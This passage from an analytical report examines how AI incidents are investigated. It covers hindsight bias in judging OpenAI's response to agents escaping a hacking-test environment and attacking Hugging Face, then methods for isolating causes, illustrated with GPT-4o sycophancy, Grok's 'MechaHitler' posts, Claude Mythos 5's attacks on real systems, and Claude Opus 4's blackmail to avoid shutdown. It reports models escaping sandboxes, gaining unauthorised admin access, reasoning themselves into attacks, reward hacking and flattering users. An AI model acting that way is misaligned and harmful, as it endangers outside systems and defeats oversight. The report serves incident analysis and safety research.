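| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitor detected a port sweep, a scan for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before |
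| 5–7 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the system offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July | Artifactory had other flaws that agents could exploit |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to stop the tests | Evidence of a link to the Hugging Face intrusion emerged the next day |

OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Press accounts were less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* replaced "triggered an earlier response" with "prevented". The article also said that OpenAI "knew in late May" what one internal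 team had observed. Both changes make the intrusion look more predictable and easier to avoid.

Roese and Vohs describe research in which people who felt in control of a situation that went wrong tended to claim that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tended to claim that they had known all along. A company such as OpenAI is therefore likely to understate how clear its warnings were, and outsiders are likely to overstate it.

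There is a serious case that OpenAI was negligent. It had built the isolated environment largely to stop uncontrolled internet access, and one of its teams saw that happen in late May. The models that took the hacking tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, so an escape was more dangerous than it would have been with an ordinary product. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, found that agents were using Artifactory in ways OpenAI had not intended, and still advised against stopping. Stopping would probably have caused little disruption, since a company can usually run a test again. After finding an administrator-level break-in on 5 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within two days.

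The evidence was arguably ambiguous at the time. OpenAI was testing whether models could find and exploit security flaws, so the port sweep in June may have looked like a model overdoing its assigned task. The sweep was inside OpenAI's own research network, and nothing in the company's account suggests that responders knew of any harm to outsiders. When they found the break-in on 5 July, they acted the same day, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer on 6 July. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI also argues that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which would make it harder for on-call staff to know whom to tell.

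Three facts would help most in choosing between these readings. The first is the number of similar alerts. OpenAI describes the alerts that preceded the intrusion but does not say how many others led to nothing. If hacking tests had set off 200 port-sweep alerts that spring, all harmless, the advice of 27 June would look routine. Letting the test continue would be much harder to defend if this was only the second such alert ever.

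The on-call staff knew about the message board, but OpenAI does not explain whether anyone had told them about the internet access in May. Somebody who knew about both would have had good reason to suspect an escape route. In July, the leaders with authority over incident response were still unaware of the message board more than a week after responders had identified it.

It remains to establish whether a stopping rule existed and what it required. After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most severe alerts: if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule would presumably have stopped the test on 27 June, provided the alert counted as severe, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. If an earlier rule already required a pause, the on-call staff broke it. If there was no rule, they had to improvise,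 and whoever approved hacking tests without one deserves the criticism. OpenAI is still writing its criteria for which behaviours staff must escalate, which suggests that the earlier guidance was incomplete at best.

The published evidence supports blaming the organisation more than the person on call. OpenAI failed to pass a warning between two groups of its staff, which would have been a fault even if no agent had reached Hugging Face. Whether the advice of 27 June was unreasonable depends on facts that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI arranged an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, but describes the review's subject as the models' behaviour rather than its staff's decisions.

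Negligence is also a separate question from whether a different decision would have prevented the intrusion. Stopping one test on 27 June might have changed little, since the agents found a new way out even after OpenAI had repaired Artifactory. Acting in May could have mattered more, because the model mainly responsible for the intrusion trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

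Hindsight may affect OpenAI's fixes too. The company says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI developed this monitoring further after studying the incident, and a monitor can more easily catch an event its designers already know about. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI reported how many false alarms the monitor raises in a normal week. Staff did receive an alert on 27 June, so a page helps only if the people who answer it are likely to stop the test.

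### Which remedies work

The best-tested remedy is to make reviewers explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and then learned which was correct. Some of them had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. Doing so reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

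The alternative need not be the opposite of what happened. In three experiments on how people judge likelihoods, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked participants to explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes. Those who explained two made less biased judgements, even when the two were not opposites. A team reviewing the 27 June alert could therefore write down why it might have come from a harmless part of the test and why it might have come from a fault in the monitor.

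Listing two or three alternative outcomes is enough. People usually find it difficult to list ten. Roese and Vohs explain that people may take this difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible, which strengthens hindsight bias.

The overall evidence for debiasing is weaker than this experiment suggests. In a meta-analysis, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Roese and Vohs, however, call listing alternatives consistently effective. Both could be right if many of the other techniques in the meta-analysis did nothing, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a short exercise has solved the problem. It also can't rely on experienced reviewers to avoid the bias, because Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias.

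Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work better than asking them to ignore it, because Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they knew. But the outcome is hard to keep secret. Every engineer in the industry has heard about the Hugging Face incident, and a reviewer who receives a single alert to assess will guess that it ended badly.

A company could get around the second problem by mixing the fateful alert with 19 others from the same period and giving all 20 to ten engineers who don't know which is which. Each engineer marks the alerts that should have stopped the run. The possible results would mean quite different things:

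| Fateful alert: engineers who would stop | Other alerts: average number who would stop | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The alert stood out, and staff should probably have acted |
| 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Staff made an ordinary decision and were unlucky |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Staff were too lenient with all such alerts |

Each engineer must see only the information available to the original staff, including any warnings the staff had received from other teams. The test also depends on the engineers' standards, and a whole profession can be too relaxed about a new kind of risk.

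Timelines that show only what people knew at each moment are easier to produce, and the table of OpenAI's warnings is a rough example. They prevent the clear mistake of blaming someone for ignoring information that emerged later. The 27 June responders, for instance, do not appear to have known that agents had gained administrator access the day before. But a timeline can't recreate uncertainty in a reader who knows the ending, and the person compiling it also knows which entries turned out to matter. The timeline will be fairer if it includes the other alerts, meetings and tasks that occupied the same staff at the time, though most readers will find these dull.

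Written predictions guard against a different weakness, faulty memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Many outcomes were surprising by their original estimates, but almost none were by the estimates they remembered.

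On-call staff could avoid this by recording, whenever they close an alert, how likely they think it is to lead to harm and why. The record would prevent anyone from misremembering what staff believed, although later readers could still be biased. It would also let the company check staff's judgement over time. If staff close 1,000 alerts and give each a 0.1% chance of leading to an accident, the company should expect about one accident. If ten follow, staff are badly underestimating the risk, and the company can show this without arguing about whether the danger was obvious in any single alert.

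### When hindsight becomes an excuse

A careless company can exploit this research. Any warning was less clear at the time than it is now, so the company can answer almost any criticism by accusing its critics of hindsight bias. The phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" can be an honest caution, but OpenAI can also use it to concede that signals existed without saying whether its staff should have acted on them.

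Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey's students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the patient's death. Outsiders judging a company rarely know what its staff knew, so a bad outcome gives them some reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes, especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead. A company that wants people to judge its decisions without regard to the result therefore has to publish what its staff knew. Until OpenAI releases a count of similar alerts and its earlier stopping rules, critics can reasonably hold the intrusion against it to some extent.

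Hindsight bias can have legal as well as reputational consequences. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. Many countries' laws judge defendants by what they could reasonably have known when they acted, but Roese and Vohs cite numerous studies in which hindsight bias affected such judgements.

Another safeguard is to separate blame from learning. Roese and Vohs consider hindsight knowledge appropriate for planning but misleading for judging people who lacked it. OpenAI can therefore introduce its 30-minute rule without admitting that the advice of 27 June was negligent. Nor would finding that the on-call staff acted reasonably be a reason to reject the rule. Fischhoff similarly calls it unfair and self-defeating to castigate people for errors in fallible systems without also improving those systems.

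Investigators can also look for negligence in cases where nothing went wrong. If staff closed most of the 999 harmless alerts without reading them, they were careless whether or not an accident followed. If they investigated each one and followed a sensible rule, the accident alone does not make them negligent. Applying the same standard to the harmless alerts takes more work than examining one disastrous decision, but it protects careful staff from blame for bad luck and prevents careless staff from dismissing criticism as hindsight.

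## Isolating the change that caused a fault

When an AI system starts to misbehave, engineers usually ask what changed. The question is sensible, but people often conclude that a change caused the failure just because it came first. A company that makes 20 changes a day to its service makes one every 72 minutes on average, so there will be a recent change to blame for any failure.

Outsiders draw the same inference from the changes they can see. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact pointed to a public instruction, added by xAI over the preceding holiday weekend, that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This explanation fitted the timing and content of the posts. But in its own account later that week, xAI blamed a separate change from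 the night of July 7, which had put old instructions back into use.

Both changes came before the posts, so timing can't show which explanation is right. Someone has to deliberately alter one thing and see whether the failure changes.

### Four tests

Engineers often start by rolling the system back to an earlier version. If the fault disappears, the cause is probably among the changes they undid. But one update may contain dozens of changes, and something else, such as another team's repair, may have stopped the fault at the same time. Engineers can check for this coincidence by running the faulty version again in a test environment to see whether the fault returns.

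Bisection narrows the search to one change. Suppose a company has made 64 changes since the last version that worked. An engineer tests the version that contains the first 32. If the fault appears, one of those 32 changes caused it; otherwise, one of the later 32 did. Halving the list each time leaves one change after six tests, and 1,000 changes would take ten.

Bisection finds the earliest version with the fault, but the change that produced that version may not be the whole cause. If the fault needs both change 10 and change 50, every version up to the 49th works and bisection identifies only change 50. Change 10 might have been the serious mistake, and change 50 might have been a harmless edit that exposed it.

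An ablation removes one component, such as a line of the model's instructions, and leaves everything else unchanged. It doesn't depend on the order of changes, so it can identify a faulty component that has been in place for years. The result holds only for the setting tested, because a line that causes a fault alongside ten others may be harmless without them.

Causes in training are more expensive to test. Developers can't remove one part of a model's training afterwards, because training spreads the effects of all the data across the same billions of numbers. They can instead take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and train two branches from it that differ in one respect. If the branches behave differently, the cause may be that one difference or the randomness in training, which would make even identically trained branches differ somewhat.

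### How many runs are enough

Random variation affects all of these tests, and five clean reruns are far too few to rule out a fault that appears in one run in ten. With 29 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 5% (0.9²⁹). Reaching the same confidence for a fault that appears in one run in 100 takes 299 runs.

These small risks add up during a bisection. If the culprit is the first of 64 changes, all six versions the engineer tests contain the fault. With 29 runs each, there is a 25% chance that at least one of them looks healthy and sends the search in the wrong direction. Using 44 runs each cuts that chance to about 6%.

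Often the fault occurs in both versions and the question is whether one has it more often. A standard approximation for the number of runs is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of runs of each version, p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. This many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Telling a 12% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 80 runs of each version, while telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,900.

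Engineers who test many possible causes also need to allow for false alarms. If they remove 20 harmless lines one at a time and use the 5% threshold for each, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear to matter. They can guard against this by using new runs to retest any line that appears to matter.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By that Sunday, staff could tell that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

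OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave the account mentioned earlier, that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

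The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the fault, because the earlier version gave more balanced responses. But it doesn't show whether one change in the update was responsible or several in combination. OpenAI could have tested the role of the new reward by training the same update again without it. If the flattery had then disappeared, the reward would have been necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such an experiment. Ezell and colleagues mention GPT-4o's flattery as a case where testing hypotheses of this kind would help explain how training choices lead to failures.

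A complete search would be much harder, because each combination of changes would need its own training run. OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them in one model. Ten such adjustments can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, so in practice developers can test only the few they have some reason to suspect.

They also need a way to measure the fault. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for flattery. It tried the update on a small number of users, but judged the trial partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If people tend to like flattery, the reward would have encouraged it and it would have improved the trial's results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response, a decision it later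 described as "the wrong call".

### Grok's old instructions

xAI's explanation of the Grok posts is more specific. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and *Groks instructies*, a web page, has a fuller copy. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to some of the software around the model added 11 outdated instructions to Grok's input. xAI disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

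xAI's staff then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three of the lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused.

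This is a better answer than a rollback alone could have given, but xAI did not publish failure rates or the number of runs. If staff removed each of the 11 lines separately and used the 5% threshold, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false alarm even if no line affected the behaviour. xAI also did not report whether each of the three lines could cause the behaviour alone. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is a recipe but more dangerous in an extremist thread, especially alongside permission to offend.

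Echoing the tone of a thread also explains some posts better than others. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, and those are hard to explain this way.

The fact that the posts stopped does not confirm that the three lines caused them. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers on the afternoon of July 8, and xAI was due to release a new version the next day. When xAI made its repair, it deleted all 11 instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system, then simulated the threads that had triggered the posts and confirmed that the problem was gone. This test is useful evidence that the whole repair worked, but the result would be the same if one of the other eight lines had caused the problem.

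Before xAI published its account, the blog post *No Grok No* collected several rival explanations. The post doubted that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have had such an effect and considered extra training the most likely cause. It also quoted someone who pointed to a larger change two days earlier, which had removed warnings about relying on X posts.

The same blog post contains some evidence for xAI's version. By all reports, Grok misbehaved only on its public account and behaved normally in private chats. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from something outside the model, such as its instructions. But the earlier changes could have made Grok more responsive to the old instructions. To check, xAI would have had to test those instructions with the earlier changes undone, and it did not report doing so.

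### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three separate faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Fix from September 4 |
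| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Occasional stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer | Rollback on September 2 |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for Google's chips | Late August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12 |

When faults overlap, the effect of a rollback is hard to interpret. When Anthropic reversed a server misconfiguration on September 2, another fault was still sending requests to the wrong servers. Anyone who judged the repair by whether complaints continued could have concluded that it had no effect.

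The spike in complaints also came long after the fault that probably contributed most to it. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more of them to the wrong servers. A bisection based on the number of complaints might well have identified that change as the cause. Undoing it would presumably have brought the share of affected requests back to about 0.8%, which could have looked like a fix even though the routing fault from August 5 remained. Anthropic's staff made a different mistake by not immediately connecting the complaints with the August 29 change.

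An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most likely next word sometimes disappeared. They later traced the problem to calculations running at different levels of numerical precision. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The August change triggered the failure, but the engineers also had to replace the faulty shortcut.

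This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. The rollback was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves open whether the bug ever affected that model.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more overlapping changes from the next spring, this time in the company's coding tool. One introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Engineers struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of their sessions.

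Another was an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably would take about 3,800 tasks per version by the formula above, although giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number. Anthropic concluded that the instruction had hurt performance "in combination with other prompt changes".

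### Where the but-for test fails

Most of these investigations rely on the but-for test, which treats something as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The test works well when there is one cause, but when there are two, it can attribute too much of the failure to each or identify neither as a cause.

Suppose a company makes two changes to an agent, A and B, and then measures how often it fails.

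| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% |
| Only A | 1% |
| Only B | 1% |
| Both | 12% |

If a system with changes A and B fails 12% of the time, and removing either change lowers the rate to 1%, then most of the failures happen only when both changes are present. An engineer who tests only the removal of A may report that A was behind 11 out of 12 failures, and a colleague who tests only the removal of B may report the same about B. Removing either change would prevent about that many failures, but the figure is not the change's share of the blame, because the two shares would add up to 22 out of 12.

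This may be roughly what happened with GPT-4o. If the company had tested each change alone in 50 runs, it would have had a 61% chance of seeing no failures from A, and the same for B. Removing only one change afterwards would look like a complete fix to anyone who didn't run enough tests to notice the remaining 1% failure rate. The change left in place could also combine badly with something the company adds later. Testing all four versions would reveal the interaction.

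The but-for test fails in the opposite direction when either of two causes is enough to produce the fault. Suppose the coding agent in the earlier example actually deletes the table of live orders. Its instructions tell it to remove every table whose name ends in "test", and an outdated inventory also lists this table as disposable. If an engineer corrects only one of these errors, the agent still deletes the table because of the other. By the but-for test, neither error counts as a cause, although each was enough on its own. Engineers can discover this by correcting both errors and then restoring each one alone.

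*Causes and Explanations* (2005), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, proposes a definition of "actual causation" (what caused a particular event) that handles such cases. Roughly, a factor caused a failure if both occurred and the failure depends on that factor under at least one way of holding other factors fixed. Further conditions limit what investigators may hold fixed and exclude irrelevant details from the cause.

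In the example, investigators can imagine that the inventory was correct. The deletion then depends on the instructions, so the instructions count as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the inventory. Halpern later revised the definition so that investigators may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the two errors together are the cause, and each is part of it.

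The definition also separates a real cause from a backup that never acted. Suppose the agent deletes the table at 11 p.m., and an old script would have deleted it at midnight. The orders would have been gone by morning even without the agent, so under the but-for test the agent is not a cause. But the script deleted nothing, because the table was already gone. If investigators hold that fact fixed and take away the agent's command, the table survives. The agent therefore caused the loss and the script did not, though the firm should also remove the script.

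Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, what counts as a cause depends on which factors investigators include, so they will miss the outdated inventory if nobody knows about it. The definition also doesn't tell an organisation which cause to fix first. It is hardest to apply where investigators understand the mechanism least, which is usually in a model's training.

### Searching for a cause in training

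Anthropic searched in detail for a training cause after the 2026 break-ins, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify an action. Staff created 12 simulated scenarios that provoked the behaviour, and a language model graded its severity from 1 to 10 (worst).

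They then compared the released model with another branch that had received more alignment training. Both came from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The extra training included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward on these only by accepting failure.

| Version | Median severity | Mean severity |
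|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 6 | 5.2 |
| Branch with more alignment training | 2 | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |

Anthropic had early versions of some of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It left them out of the released version's training, partly because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Staff also found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

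The comparison supports that view, but it doesn't show that leaving out the tasks created the biased reasoning. The shared starting point already had a median of 6, and the released model improved on it. At most, training on those tasks would have removed more of a problem that began earlier.

The released version also had changed rewards, which penalised the model for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This is a confounder because a model that has learned not to ask questions might be more likely to assume that it has permission to continue. Anthropic doesn't report whether the branch with more alignment training had the same changed rewards. Anthropic would need four branches to separate the two explanations: one with the extra tasks, one with the changed rewards, one with both and one with neither.

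Even then, two training runs with the same settings can produce somewhat different models. When Anthropic was choosing which version to release, it measured slightly worse alignment in the version without the tasks, but the gap was within the variation between earlier runs. The later comparison uses one model from each branch. Finding out how much of the gap was due to chance would require repeating the training, because running more scenarios would only measure those two models more precisely.

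Anthropic also searched the training records for tasks that might have taught the behaviour. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's practice episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in the process. Because the rate did not rise, Anthropic concluded that its training did not directly encourage the habit. That seems plausible for the training as a whole, but a small set of flawed tasks could still have rewarded it. In some computer tasks, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or invented data because it reasoned that the website was simulated. The website was indeed simulated, but the model may have learned to make the same assumption elsewhere.

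The cause isn't clear from the figures for those tasks either. Late in training, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts in this way in about 0.14% of episodes of certain computer and website tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so in 0.21%, yet it showed much less biased reasoning in the severity tests.

Another experiment added a suspected cause instead of removing one. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did. Reward hacking can therefore lead to such attacks, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape their test environments,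 but has not confirmed this. The company found no single root cause for biased reasoning.

Trends across model generations are weaker evidence than branches. Anthropic's older models had median severity scores of about 5 to 7, while the two newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 1. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better training tasks. But generations can differ in many other ways, such as size, data and rewards. The trend is also uneven, since Mythos Preview scored 1 and the later Mythos 5 scored 4.

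The choice of scenarios could also exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic built them to provoke biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models. If it kept only the scenarios on which those models did badly, any model not used in the selection would tend to look better. However, Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so it can't have trained the newer models to pass this test.

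### Did stories about evil AI cause blackmail?

Anthropic has made a bolder claim about the cause of an older fault. In up to 96% of runs in 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Palat, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). In a more technical post, the company wrote a little more cautiously that the model "most likely learned" its unsafe behaviour through science fiction stories (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026).

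Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives two possible explanations for the blackmail. It might have come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, with later training failing to suppress it. Or the rewards in later training might have accidentally encouraged it. To investigate, Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its later training that focused on alignment. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which Anthropic took as support for the pre-training explanation.

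The result suggests that Anthropic's alignment training was too weak. It is less informative about the rest of the later training, which the reduced version largely left out and which might have made things worse. Even if the behaviour came from pre-training, stories about evil AI are only one possible source. The internet also contains many accounts of people blackmailing each other, and the test gave the model a secret it could use.

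Anthropic's remedies don't identify the source either. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That drop would be expected if evil-AI stories were the cause, but good examples could work whatever the cause was. Another successful remedy taught the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, so it did not depend on replacing one portrayal of AI with another. *Teaching Claude why* refers readers to further experiments on the origin of the behaviour, but describes no model trained without the suspect text.

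In a much more direct test, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) pre-trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. Only some of the scenarios matched documents that the researchers had added to the training data.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
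|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

These results are strong evidence that text about AI can influence how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that evil portrayals are the main problem. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so removing the hostile portrayals may not be the only cause of the fall from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about misaligned AI made little difference in matching scenarios and none in the others, while adding documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect.

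A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect near-random choices by a small model. The error margins cover variation across eight prompt wordings, but not across repeated training runs.

Later training also changed how the models ranked. After the same further training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away. If so, removing stories about evil AI from a model's training data could backfire, though one result from small models is not enough to rely on.

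There is also some evidence that later training can cause this kind of misbehaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on invented records of AI agents using tools. The model then leaked confidential information more often in Anthropic's test scenarios, and filtering the training data did not meaningfully reduce the effect. But blackmail stayed below 3%, and the experiment used another company's model, so it doesn't show that Claude's later training was at fault.

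Anthropic's claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that the published evidence doesn't establish. Testing it properly would mean pre-training two versions of a Claude model, one of them without hostile portrayals of AI but with neutral discussion left in, then giving both the same later training and the blackmail test. That would take a huge amount of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and a leading model needs far more. Adding good examples takes much less, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of pre-training. A developer can therefore apply a remedy long before it has the computing to find out what caused the problem.

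## Replaying an incident with one thing changed

Training a second model to test a suspected cause is expensive, but investigators can also experiment on the model that failed. In a method called resampling, they restart it from a point in the transcript, often after editing something, and count how many times it acts the same way.

### How a replay works

To replay the near-deletion, investigators would first choose a decision point, such as the step just before the agent issued the delete command. They would give the model everything it had received up to that step and let it continue 100 times with nothing changed. Suppose it issues the command in 60 of those runs. They then change the ending of the table's name from "test" to "live" and run the model another 100 times. The name helped to cause the command if the command appears in only five of the edited runs, but not if it still appears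 in about 60.

The unedited runs are necessary because the original event happened only once. The transcript would look the same whether the model issues that command nearly every time or one time in 20.

Investigators can replay an AI incident with one thing changed because restoring the text the model had received puts it back in the same position, with no memory of the outcome or of earlier replays. The model's weights stay the same while it runs, and nearly everything that distinguishes one moment of a run from another is in that text. Nobody can do this with a pilot or a surgeon. A pilot who repeats a bad landing in a simulator remembers how the first one ended, and a different pilot has different training and habits.

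Replaying an incident requires the same model and its complete input. That is why METR's list of what outside investigators need, as reported by The Decoder, includes being able to run the models themselves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay on investigating models' motives, adds that a company must at least keep the message history and snapshots of the file system.

Investigators also have to decide how far each replay should run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task uses a lot of resources and is hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Replaying only one decision avoids these problems, but a model that does not act at that step might still act ten steps later.

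### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the three Claude models behind the break-ins had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of a simulated hacking exercise, because their instructions said they had no internet access. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). If that was right, the most urgent remedy was to secure the test environments.

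The explanation was plausible, because such exercises often include realistic details and two of the three models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. But Anthropic inferred what the models believed largely from what they wrote. Even on that evidence, the explanation fitted Claude Opus 4.7 poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that this model had recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and had carried on.

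Anthropic had already given reason for doubt in June, when it released Mythos 5. It reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these acts were transgressive.

TechSpot reported that by the end of August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based solely on the model's own statements, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It still considers the misconfigured network the proximate cause, but it changed its explanation of why the models went on to attack once they were online.

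### Testing Mythos 5's stated belief

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less often. Anthropic tested this before the model's 58th action, when it was still exploring, and before its 67th, when it was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package. Staff edited a tool output or inserted a new one to include signs of a real or a fake system, such as certificate details. The model then continued for five turns.

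At the later point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays when given evidence that it was, up from about 11%. But the share of replays in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, it acted outside the test environment in between 74% and 89% of replays, whatever evidence it received. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

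Staff then replayed the incident with a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulation. The model never continued with its original route in these replays, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

The July explanation implied that the model would have held back if it had realised its targets might be real. In the replays, it wrote that they might be real but went ahead about as often. Its belief still mattered somewhat, since an unambiguous statement ended the original attack. The results fit a model that continues as long as it has any doubt that its targets are real.

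The rise to 88% probably exaggerates how much the evidence changed the model's view. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might 10% of the time without added evidence and 17% of the time with evidence that the situation was real, and the margins of error overlap. The model may often have repeated the new evidence in its reasoning without drawing a conclusion about harm.

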